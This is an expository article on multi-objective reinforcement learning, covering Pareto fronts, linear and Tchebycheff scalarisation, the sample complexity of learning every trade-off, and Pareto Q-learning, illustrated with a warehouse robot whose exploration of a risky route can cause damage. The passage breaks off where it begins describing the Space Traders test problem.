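# Learning the full Pareto front in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and the exploration risks it creates

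## Several rewards, many best policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent is in a *state* (such as a robot's position and battery level), takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy picks one at random with set probabilities. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ below 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

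At first the agent does not know where its actions lead or what rewards they bring, and it can find out only by trying them. *Exploration* means taking an action to learn what it does, even though another action looks better so far. The agent gives up some reward while it explores, and the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* lists the trade-off between exploring and exploiting what the agent already knows among the main points of the subject.

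Most real tasks have several objectives. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), the operator of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant wants energy, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. Engineers commonly combine such objectives into one reward, such as a bonus for power minus a penalty for floods. They train the agent, look at what it does, adjust the numbers and train again. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", because the engineers see only the behaviours produced by the numbers they guess. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a separate reward for each objective.

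The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. Only the last item differs from the single-objective model: $\mathbf{R}$ returns a vector of $d \geq 2$ rewards, one per objective. A policy $\pi$ therefore has a *vector return*, the list of expected total rewards it earns:

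$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector from the first step, $\mathbf{r}_2$ is the one from the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

### A robot with three routes

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from the shelves to the packing station and tries to maximize two rewards, one for speed and one for saving energy. It can take three routes. To keep the arithmetic simple, it makes only one decision per run, so it has one state, three actions and three deterministic policies.

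| Route | Speed | Energy saving | Chance of damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wall corridor | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| B, main aisle | 5 | 6 | 0.05 |
| C, loading dock | 9 | 7 | 0.30 |

With one reward, any two policies compare: one is better, or they tie. With two rewards they may not. A saves more energy than C, C is faster than A, and nothing in the numbers settles which is preferable. What remains is a weaker comparison called *dominance*. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

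$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for some } j$$

The loading dock dominates the main aisle, since 9 > 5 and 7 > 6. An operator who wants more speed and more energy saving has no reason to prefer B, however she weighs the two. Neither A nor C dominates the other.

The *Pareto front* is the set of vector returns of all policies that no other policy dominates. For the robot's three deterministic policies, it consists of two points, (2, 9) and (9, 7). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for the policies themselves, while *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) reserves it for their vector returns.

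Damage is not one of the robot's rewards, so it did not affect which routes are on the front. The dock route is on the front and dominates the main aisle, even though the robot damages something in three out of ten runs through the dock.

### Weighting the rewards

To choose a point on the front, someone has to state how much each objective counts. A *preference vector* $\mathbf{w}$ assigns each objective a weight, and a *scalarisation* uses these weights to turn a vector return into one number. The simplest scalarisation is linear, a weighted sum of the returns, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

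Linear scalarisation is popular because it turns a problem with several rewards into an ordinary problem with one. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so an engineer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives. Standard algorithms can then solve the one-reward problem, and a classical theorem guarantees that it has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

Let $w$ be the weight on speed and $1 - w$ the weight on energy saving. The three routes then score:

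- A: $2w + 9(1 - w) = 9 - 7w$
- B: $5w + 6(1 - w) = 6 - w$
- C: $9w + 7(1 - w) = 7 + 2w$

B scores lower than C at every weight. A and C tie when $9 - 7w = 7 + 2w$, which gives $w = 2/9$, or about 0.22. Below that weight the wall corridor is best, and above it the loading dock is.

The robot's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weight. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.9 has no effect, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 sends the robot from the harmless corridor to the dock. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that an engineer can't double a power plant's output just by doubling the reward for it. The switching point also depends on the units. If the warehouse measured energy saving in units a tenth the size, A would become (2, 90) and C (9, 70), and the robot would change routes at $w = 20/27$, about 0.74. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective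 MDPs?*, note that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

A weight of exactly zero causes a different problem. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions that both earn 0.8 on the first objective, while one earns 0.2 on the second and the other earns 0.7. If only the first objective has weight, the actions tie, and the learner may well choose the one that is worse on the second. Strictly positive weights prevent this.

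### Points that no weight can find

Linear weighting has a worse defect, which the robot's three routes are too few to show. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from a 1982 paper by White, with one state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) every time the agent takes them. Among the three policies that always repeat one action, none dominates another, so all three returns are on the front. The first action scores $3w$ and the second $3(1 - w)$, and at least one of these is 1.5 or more whatever $w$ is. The third action always scores 1, so no linear weighting selects it, even for an owner who wants some of both rewards and would gladly accept it.

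Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outward across the plot of returns until it touches the last point. The last point it touches is always one that bulges outward, so it can't be (1, 1), which sits in a dent between its neighbours. A front with such a dent is non-convex. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) write in *Divide and Conquer* that methods based on linear scalarisation can't fully recover a non-convex front, which may arise whenever the agent has to act deterministically.

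Randomness fills the dent. Let the agent toss a coin before it starts and then always take the first action on heads and always the second on tails. Its expected reward per step is (1.5, 1.5), which dominates (1, 1). The same trick works for any two policies. If the agent follows one with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1 - p$, its vector return is

$$p\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi_1} + (1 - p)\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi_2}$$

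and as $p$ runs from 0 to 1 this traces the straight line between the two returns. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex, by definition. So once an operator allows such mixtures, the set of achievable returns is convex.

Roijers and colleagues show that no policy lies beyond the outer edge of these mixtures. A policy beyond that edge would beat every mixture under some linear weighting. But for every linear weighting, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any other policy, and the mixtures include every deterministic policy.

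Qiu and colleagues credit Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, with the proof that the achievable set is convex for stochastic policies in general. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the set is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, when there are finitely many states and actions. Li and colleagues show that its corners belong to deterministic policies. With two objectives, the full front is therefore made up of corner points joined by straight lines. With three or more, reconstructing the faces from the corners is harder.

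For the robot, the front becomes the segment from (2, 9) to (9, 7). Flipping a fair coin to choose between the corridor and the dock gives (5.5, 8) on average, which is better than the main aisle on both objectives.

Linear weights can make every mixture of A and C optimal, but they cannot single one out. At $w = 2/9$ all the mixtures score 67/9, and at any other weight a pure route wins, so an operator who wants the even mixture has no weight that selects it alone. Qiu and colleagues criticise linear scalarisation for this lack of control and prefer the Tchebycheff rule. That rule takes the best value attainable on each objective separately, multiplies a policy's shortfall from each by the objective's weight, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. (The exact formula adds a small constant to each shortfall.) The robot's best values are 9 and 9. With weights 2/9 on speed and 7/9 on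 energy saving, the even mixture has weighted shortfalls of 3.5 × 2/9 and 1 × 7/9, both equal to 7/9. Any shift towards A or C raises one of them, so the even mixture is the only optimum. With equal weights and no mixing, the rule also selects White's third action, since (1, 1) falls short by 2 on each objective while the other two actions fall short by 3 on one.

The drawback is that the scores for individual steps no longer add up to the score for the total. Suppose an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), and the target is (3, 3). The total meets the target, so the shortfall is zero. Scoring each step separately, with equal weights, gives a shortfall of 1.5 each time. Most standard algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which needs scores that add because it calculates the value of a state as the next reward plus the value of what follows.

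### What an average hides

Convexity is a property of expected returns. The robot averages (5.5, 8), but no single run earns that. Half the runs earn (2, 9) and half earn (9, 7), and the average damage rate of 0.15 comes entirely from the runs through the dock. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user. Hayes and colleagues distinguish users who care about the average over many runs, like a commuter who may be late now and then, from users who get only one run, like a patient choosing a treatment. For a dam, they would rule out any random policy that has some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below, however good its average return.

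Röpke and colleagues likewise observe that practitioners often prefer deterministic policies for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability. But *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that searching only deterministic policies is insufficient when fairness between objectives matters, because stochastic policies can reach outcomes that no deterministic policy can. Before choosing an algorithm, a designer has to decide whether to allow stochastic policies, because that decision changes the shape of the front.

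An agent with memory can sometimes avoid relying on chance. In White's example, an agent that alternates deterministically between the first two actions dominates one that always takes the third whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

### One policy or all of them

If the operator knows her preference vector in advance and it will not change, the agent needs to learn only one policy, which is called *single-policy learning*. If she does not know it yet, or expects it to change, the agent can learn a policy for every trade-off on the Pareto front and leave the choice for later. This is called *full-front learning* or multi-policy learning.

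The simplest way to learn a front is to fix a weight, train, and repeat with the next weight. For the robot, trying speed weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 takes eleven rounds of training. Three of them produce the corridor and eight produce the dock, so nine rounds only repeat a policy the operator already has. The number of weight vectors to try grows quickly with more objectives, and *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* calls an exhaustive search of them impractical.

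How much of that effort an agent can save depends partly on what data it can learn from. An *on-policy* method, such as SARSA, learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. An *off-policy* method, such as Q-learning, learns the value of the best policy from data gathered while following a different one. The difference matters more with several rewards than with one. If the robot records both its speed and its energy saving on every run, an off-policy learner can rescore old runs under any new weights and learn from them again, whereas an on-policy learner needs fresh runs of each new policy.

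In both cases, the robot has to try the routes first. If the operator knows that speed's weight is 0.1, she wants the corridor, which scores 8.3 against the dock's 7.2, and her robot can stop visiting the dock once it is reasonably sure that the corridor scores higher. An operator who wants the whole front also needs good estimates for the dock, which the robot can get only by going there.

How much more must an agent explore to learn every trade-off on the front instead of one, and how often does that extra exploration take it into states where it does harm? How much of the extra exploration can a designer cut or constrain without losing trade-offs somebody will want?

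## Estimating how much more exploration the full front needs

Theorists measure how much exploration a problem needs by its *sample complexity*, the number of runs an agent needs before it can, with high probability, produce a policy whose expected return is within a chosen accuracy ε of the best possible. Full-front learning is harder than single-policy learning because one batch of data has to yield a good policy for every preference vector, including one that the operator picks only after the agent has stopped exploring.

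In *Accommodating Picky Customers*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) study *preference-free exploration*, in which the agent collects data before it knows any preference and must later compute a good policy for whichever one it receives. Their example is a self-driving car whose developer must finish training it before knowing whether a passenger prefers a steady ride or fast acceleration.

### Exploring with the rewards set to zero

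The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, PF-UCB, has an exploration phase and a planning phase. While it explores, the agent ignores the rewards altogether. Before each run it does the following:

1. It counts $N(s,a)$, the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and estimates the probability of each next state from how often that state followed.
2. It gives each state and action an *exploration bonus*, an artificial reward for trying what it has seldom tried. The main part of the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\min\{d,S\}\,H^2/N(s,a)}$, where $d$ is the number of objectives, $S$ the number of states and $H$ the number of steps in a run. Four times as many visits halve it.
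3. It works backwards from the last step of the run and calculates, for every state, the largest total bonus it can expect to collect from there.
4. It follows the policy that collects this total, and records where each action led.

The backward calculation lets the agent plan its exploration. An agent using PF-UCB will pass through familiar states, where little bonus is left, to reach one it has hardly visited. An agent that only picked the least-tried action in its current state could keep revisiting familiar states for a long time. For the one-step robot, the route with the fewest tries always has the largest bonus, so the robot ends up trying all three routes equally often.

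In the planning phase, the operator provides a preference vector, and the agent collects no more data. For each of its $K$ runs, the agent repeats the backward calculation with the weighted rewards put back in and a smaller bonus, using only the data it had before that run. This produces $K$ policies. The agent returns one of them at random because the proof bounds their average error, not the error of the last one.

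The proof ties the planning error to the bonuses. Wu and colleagues make the exploration bonuses large enough that each planned policy's error is at most about 2.72 times the total bonus the agent expected to collect on the matching run. Since bonuses shrink with every visit, their sum over all runs grows only like $\sqrt{K}$. Dividing by $K$ gives an average error of order $\sqrt{\min\{d,S\}\,H^3SA/K}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. To push this below ε, the agent needs a number of runs of order

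$$K \approx \frac{\min\{d,S\}\cdot H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The formula assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, so a return can be as large as $H$.

The factor $\min\{d,S\}$ comes from having to serve every preference. The agent needs infinitely many sets of estimates to be accurate at once, where a single preference would need only one. Nearby preferences have nearly the same values, so it is enough for the estimates to be accurate on a fine grid of preferences. A grid with spacing η in $d$ dimensions has roughly $(1/\eta)^d$ points, and the number of tries needed grows with the logarithm of that number, $d\log(1/\eta)$, which gives the factor $d$. When there are more objectives than states, a grid over the value functions themselves needs fewer points, because each value function is a list of $S$ numbers, so the factor never exceeds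 $S$.

### Three times one objective

A larger warehouse might have 100 states and three rewards, for speed, energy saving and quietness. The factor rises from 1 with one reward to 3 with all three, so by this bound learning the whole front takes about three times as many runs as learning one objective.

The extreme case is *reward-free exploration*, which Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced in 2020. The agent must prepare for any reward function, not only mixtures of three given ones. The sample complexity then grows with $S^2$, so the factor is 100. Knowing that the operator will only ask for mixtures of speed, energy saving and quietness therefore reduces the exploration needed by a factor of about 33.

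*Task-agnostic exploration* lies between these settings. The agent must later serve a fixed list of tasks whose rewards it cannot see while exploring. Wu and colleagues show that for $M$ tasks, the bound for PF-UCB has $\log M$ in place of $\min\{d,S\}$. They also report an error in the proof of an earlier bound for this setting and say that the repaired bound would grow with $S^2$ instead of $S$.

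| What one batch of data must support | Growth of the upper bound, without horizon factors | Factor for S = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One known preference | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| A list of $M$ tasks | $SA\log M/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.3 for 10 tasks |
| Every preference over $d$ objectives | $\min\{d,S\}\,SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 3 for 3 objectives |
| Every possible reward function | $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |

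These ratios are more useful than the absolute numbers, which are not suitable for budgeting a project. With 4 actions, 20 steps per run and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula for three objectives gives 960 million runs, excluding the unknown constants and the logarithms.

The ratio of three compares PF-UCB on three objectives with PF-UCB on one. Wu and colleagues also have a sharper algorithm for preferences that the agent sees before each run, and with one objective its guarantee corresponds to $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The guarantee for preference-free exploration is worse than this by a further factor of $H$. They attribute the gap to the exploration bonus, which cannot depend on the preference, and leave closing it as an open problem. Their full theorem also has a second term, $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon$, which does not depend on the number of objectives. In the example, this term is smaller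 than the main term only when ε is below $dH/S = 0.6$, so the ratio of three applies to fairly precise learning. At coarser accuracy, a large part of the required exploration is the same for one objective as for three.

### Whether the extra factor is unavoidable

An upper bound shows that some method needs no more than so many runs. It does not rule out a better method. For that, Wu and colleagues construct an environment that is hard to explore, and argue that any algorithm needs at least order

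$$\frac{\min\{d,S\}\cdot H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs to succeed in it with probability 0.9. Apart from one factor of $H$, this would match the upper bound.

The environment consists of many copies of one small decision. In each copy, the agent picks one of $A$ actions and moves to one of $d$ final states, each with probability close to $1/d$. The actions differ only in these probabilities, which they shift by at most $\varepsilon/d$. Each final state gives a different reward. An agent that must serve every preference has to measure the shifts for every action and final state, which should take about $dA/\varepsilon^2$ runs.

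Wu and colleagues then place $n$ copies at the tips of a branching tree, with $n$ proportional to the number of states. For each tip, some preference makes that tip so valuable that any good policy goes there at least half the time. The agent therefore has to solve all $n$ copies, and it can visit only one per run. It also stays in its final state until the run ends, which multiplies the loss from a small mistake by up to $H$, so it must measure the shifts about $H$ times more finely. That takes $H^2$ times as many runs. Multiplying these factors gives $n \cdot dAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs.

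A preference must single out one of $n$ tips using only $d$ numbers. Wu and colleagues address this limit with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting many nearly perpendicular vectors into a space of few dimensions. The number of dimensions has to grow only with the logarithm of $n$, but the constants in their proof require it to be more than 51,200 times that logarithm, so the argument does not apply to an operator with three objectives.

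Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, points out a more basic problem with the proof of the lower bound. The weights in a preference vector sum to 1, so if two actions differ by at most $2\varepsilon/d$ in the probability of each final state, their weighted scores also differ by at most $2\varepsilon/d$. The proof requires the agent to be accurate to $\varepsilon/12$ in each copy. With 24 or more objectives, $2\varepsilon/d$ is no larger than $\varepsilon/12$, so every action is accurate enough and the agent can pick one without exploring. The original construction by Jin and colleagues does not have this problem, because in reward-free exploration half of the final states can give a reward of 1, and two actions can then differ by as much as $\varepsilon$. The objection does not affect the upper bound, but it leaves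 the lower bound without a valid proof as written. It also casts doubt on a claim that Wu and colleagues derive from the lower bound, that learning with more than two objectives is harder when an adversary picks a new preference before each run.

Wang proves a replacement for a different kind of access. The agent has a simulator (a *generative model*), which returns a next state for any state and action it asks about, and it knows the $m$ reward functions. The number of queries it needs to serve every linear preference is then of order

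$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\min\{S,\ \log(em)\}$$

where $H$ now stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon of a discounted problem, and $e$ is 2.718. Wang proves this as both an upper and a lower bound, up to logarithms in the other quantities, provided that ε is at most $H/4096$. The lower bound holds even for agents that choose their queries adaptively and return randomised policies.

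This bound grows with the logarithm of the number of objectives, while the earlier bound grows in proportion to the number itself. For three objectives, $\log(3e)$ is about 2.1, and the bounds leave out too many constants for the difference between 2.1 and 3 to matter much. For 50 objectives in the warehouse with 100 states, the factor falls from 50 to 4.9.

The reduction comes from a more efficient way of covering the preferences. If we treat the weights as probabilities, we can draw $k$ objectives at random with those probabilities and average their reward functions. When $k$ is about $\log(4SA)/(2\eta^2)$, at least one possible draw gives an average within $\eta$ of the weighted reward for every state and action. There are at most $m^k$ different averages, and the logarithm of that number is $k\log m$. Using this cover directly at the finest resolution would multiply the required exploration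 by about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wang avoids this with successively finer approximations, in which each refinement changes the values less than the one before and so needs less precision.

Wang's bound assumes a simulator, so it does not cover a robot that has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. For agents that learn from whole runs, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound of order $SAH^3\min\{\log M, S\}/\varepsilon^2$ for $M$ reward functions, and lists recent methods whose main term grows with $\log M$. The growth is again logarithmic, but learning a good policy for each reward on a list does not guarantee a good policy for every mixture of them. Wang gives an example with three actions that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). A learner that only has to serve the two rewards separately can return the first two actions and leave out the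 third, even though the third is best for anyone who weights the rewards equally.

### When the rewards are unknown too

PF-UCB assumes that the $d$ reward functions are fully known when it plans and that only the transitions are unknown. The one-step robot would then have nothing to explore, because it would already have the table of routes.

Qiu and colleagues drop the assumption. Their agent estimates the rewards from the same data as the transitions and receives bonuses for visiting states where it is unsure of either. It explores once, for on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and can then compute a policy for any number of preferences under the Tchebycheff rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall. Their method for a single preference also takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, but it has to explore again for each new preference, so exploring once saves more runs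 as the operator considers more preferences.

Wu and colleagues note that their results extend beyond linear weights to any bounded rule that changes smoothly with the preference. But they apply the rule to the rewards at each step, and the Tchebycheff rule works only on total rewards, so it needed its own algorithm. Qiu and colleagues prove their guarantee for stochastic policies in environments with finitely many states and actions.

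### What a known preference saves

All of these bounds describe the worst environment of a given size. In that environment, knowing the preference helps little, because good and bad actions differ by only about ε and the agent has to measure nearly everything to that precision. Most tasks contain some plainly bad options, which an agent that knows its preference can quickly identify and stop exploring. A worst-case ratio does not account for the exploration this avoids.

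The robot example shows how large the effect can be. At a speed weight of 0.1, the wall corridor A scores 8.3 and the loading dock C scores 7.2, a gap of 1.1.

Suppose that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. After $n$ tries, the average score of a route has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$. A simple rule is to try both routes until two standard errors fit into half of the gap between them:

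$$2\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \leq \frac{\Delta}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{64}{\Delta^2}$$

For Δ = 1.1 this gives 53 tries of each route.

Suppose the operator wants a policy within 0.1 of the best at every weight. A and C tie at a weight of 2/9. Very close to the tie, either route will do, but a little further away the gap reaches 0.1 and the robot must choose the better route. It therefore has to be able to detect a gap of 0.1, which by the same rule takes 6,400 tries of each route. The number of tries grows with the inverse square of the gap, so this is $(1.1/0.1)^2 = 121$ times as many as a gap of 1.1 requires, whatever the standard deviation is. The robot sometimes damages things on route C, so each extra try of C risks more damage.

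The main aisle B trails the best route by 2.4 at a weight of 0.1 and by at least 5/3 at every weight, so even an operator who wants the whole front has no use for it. A learner that discards clearly inferior routes needs only twice as many tries of B to cover the front as it needs for the weight of 0.1 alone. Learners such as PF-UCB cannot discard any routes, because they set the rewards to zero while they explore.

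| Route | Tries if the speed weight is known to be 0.1 | Tries for every weight, discarding clear losers | Tries for every weight, rewards set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wall corridor | 53 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| B, main aisle | 12 | 24 | 6,400 |
| C, loading dock | 53 | 6,400 | 6,400 |

The two right-hand columns are for the same target and differ only in whether the robot observes its rewards while exploring. Observing them reduces the number of tries by almost a third.

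The ratio of 121 depends on the preference and accuracy chosen here. If the gap at the known preference is Δ and the front has to be accurate to ε, the ratio is $(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2$, or 1 if the gap is smaller than ε. At a speed weight of 0, the gap between A and C is 2 and the ratio is 400. At 0.2, the gap is 0.2 and the ratio is only 4. At the tie, the ratio is 1, so knowing the preference saves no exploration. A designer can make a rough estimate of the ratio for her own task with gaps from a short pilot study. She can expect the largest ratios when the operator already has a clear favourite.

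The added risk also depends on which option the operator prefers. An operator with a speed weight of 0.4 prefers the dock by 1.6, so she would send the robot there even if she didn't want the whole front. If she does ask for the whole front, most of the extra tries are of the corridor, which is harmless.

### Finding the Pareto set of a bandit

The robot's choice among the three routes is a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard model of a repeated choice with only one state. Each action is called an arm and gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown mean. In the multi-objective version, the reward is a vector. *Pareto set identification* is the task of finding every arm that no other arm dominates, in as few tries as possible.

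The inverse-square rule reappears there in general form. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) bounds the number of tries by a sum of terms

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta_i^2}\,\log(\cdots)$$

where σ measures the noise and each gap $\Delta_i$ measures how hard it is to decide whether an arm belongs to the Pareto set. The result assumes that each arm's mean rewards depend linearly on known features of the arm, so that a try of one arm also gives information about others. The number of objectives appears only inside the logarithm. What makes a bandit expensive is an arm that barely belongs to the Pareto set or barely misses it.

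Such arms are common enough to be a problem. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*, warn that finding the exact Pareto set can take a very large number of tries, and quantify how many fewer a learner needs when it looks for at most $k$ of the optimal arms. They test their strategy on a choice between Covid-19 vaccination strategies with several measures of immune response. The number of tries matters in such a trial because each one involves a person.

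Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, fix the learner's budget of tries and study how often it gets the Pareto set wrong. Their algorithms estimate how hard each arm is to classify and eliminate arms step by step, and the probability of an error falls exponentially as the budget grows. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (2025) instead adapts Track-and-Stop, which keeps re-estimating which arms need the most tries and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, extend the problem to arms that must also meet minimum standards.

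All of these methods divide their tries unevenly, as in the middle column of the robot's table. They support the reasoning behind the 121-fold figure, though not the figure itself, and they cover only problems with one state. In a larger environment, an agent may need to pass through many states to try an action once, and one run can provide data about several policies, so the ratio for whole policies could be smaller or larger than the bandit formula predicts.

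### Evidence that several objectives cost nothing extra

Having several rewards makes learning harder only when the agent has to be ready for preferences it cannot predict. If the preference is fixed, or drawn from a fixed distribution, Wu and colleagues consider the problem no more challenging than learning from one reward, because the agent can combine the rewards and run a standard algorithm.

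Guan and Xu (2026) go further and answer no to the question in their title, *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* They measure a learner by its *Pareto regret*, which is the sum of the chosen arm's shortfall over all its tries. An arm's shortfall is the amount one would have to add to all of its rewards before no other arm dominated it. For the robot, B has a shortfall of 1 because C beats it by 1 on energy saving. A and C have none.

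Their algorithm looks for the objective with the clearest winner. For each objective, it keeps the two arms that could plausibly be best. It tries the more uncertain of these arms until, on some objective, the leader's lowest plausible value is above the runner-up's highest, and from then on it uses only that leader. With $K$ arms and $T$ tries, the Pareto regret is of order $K\log T/g$, where $g$ is the largest lead that a winner has on any objective. For example, if the lead is 0.001 on one objective and 1 on another, $g$ is 1. The number of objectives does not appear in the main term. On data from Spotify, Guan and Xu report a Pareto regret at least 111 times lower than that of the methods they compared it with.

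This result is correct, but it doesn't apply to learning the full front. Pareto regret is zero for any arm in the Pareto set, so the learner can stop exploring once it has found one. For the robot, the dock leads on speed by 4, while the corridor leads on energy saving by only 2. The algorithm would most likely settle on the dock and never learn whether the corridor is a good alternative. An operator who wants to see her options would get only one, and she couldn't choose which. Guan and Xu themselves find that the method does worse on a measure of fairness between objectives in some of their data.

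A stronger challenge comes from large environments. The factor of 100 for reward-free exploration applies to *tabular* problems, in which the agent learns about each state separately. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study *linear* decision processes, in which the agent knows a list of $p$ features for every state and action. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Their algorithm explores without any reward and can afterwards handle every linear reward function, using order $p^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ runs for small enough $\varepsilon$. They also prove that an agent that knows its one reward from the start needs at least order $p^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Both counts grow as $p^2$, so preparing for every linear reward does not worsen the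 dependence on the number of features.

Part of their method shows how exploring everything can take fewer runs than it seems to. Suppose that even the best policy for reaching some region gets there in only one run out of $2^i$. The agent then needs about $2^i$ runs for each sample from that region. But since no policy spends much time there, errors about the region have little effect on any return, and the agent can use much rougher estimates. This offsets the extra runs per sample enough that rare regions do not dominate the total.

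The result has two limits that matter for a designer. First, it leaves out the horizon, and the two bounds differ by a factor of $H^3$, which is 8,000 for runs of 20 steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better proofs to close this gap from both sides, but nobody can yet rule out a large difference in the exploration needed. Second, the result compares only worst cases. The lower bound uses a problem with $p$ unknown quantities, all small and all relevant to the best action, so an agent has to explore in every direction even if it knows exactly what its owner wants. By contrast, the robot at a speed weight of 0.1 can stop visiting the dock after 53 tries.

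## Choosing how to search for the front

The search procedure affects which behaviours an agent tries while it learns and which trade-offs it misses if it stops early, neither of which is determined by the bounds on sample complexity.

### Storing several values for each action

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action: the expected return if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014, stores a set of vectors instead, one for each non-dominated way of carrying on. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner does the following:

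1. It updates its average of the reward vector for $a$ in $s$.
2. It pools the vectors stored for all the actions in $s'$ and deletes those that another vector dominates.
3. It discounts the remaining vectors, adds the average reward to each, and uses the result as the new set for $a$ in $s$.

Suppose the agent in White's example acts twice, without discounting, and each action gives a reward of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). Adding each possible first reward to each possible second reward gives nine sums. After the learner deletes duplicates and dominated vectors, five remain: (6, 0), (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 6). Pareto Q-learning finds all five, including (4, 1) and (1, 4), which no linear weighting selects. To follow one of these plans, the agent picks a vector and, at each step, takes the action whose set contains that vector minus the rewards already received.

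The sets grow with the length of the run, and randomness makes them grow much faster. If an action can lead to either of two states, each with five vectors, a deterministic agent can combine any plan for one state with any plan for the other, giving 25 combinations. Röpke and colleagues write that methods for learning the front of deterministic policies had succeeded only in environments without randomness. Li and colleagues write that methods based on Q-learning suit only discrete actions, because they must compare the values of all actions in a state.

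While it learns, the agent also needs a rule for choosing between sets of vectors. One option is to score each set by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region of objective space that it dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives and one vector per route, this is the area of a rectangle. If the reference point is (0, 0), the warehouse robot's loading dock scores 9 × 7 = 63, the main aisle 5 × 6 = 30 and the wall corridor 2 × 9 = 18. A robot that usually picks the highest score will mostly visit the dock, where it does the most damage. It will also prefer the main aisle to the corridor, although the corridor is on the front and the main aisle is not.

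The ranking depends on the reference point. Measured from (0, 6.5), the corridor scores 5, the dock 4.5 and the main aisle 0. A better rule scores a route by how much it adds to the area the robot already has. Once the robot knows the dock's value, the corridor adds 4 to the original area and the main aisle adds 0.

A *softmax* rule spreads the tries more widely. It picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more equal. With the first set of scores and a temperature of 20, the robot takes the dock 77% of the time, the main aisle 15% and the corridor 8%. Vector values have no natural score to put into this formula, so Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale (2017) devised softmax strategies for them.

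### Why randomness misleads value-based learners

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) use one of those strategies, softmax-t, for exploration in the experiments in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. Their test problem, Space Traders, has only two decisions. A ship flies from planet A to planet B with a cargo and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly directly, fly indirectly or teleport. The owner wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88% of missions.

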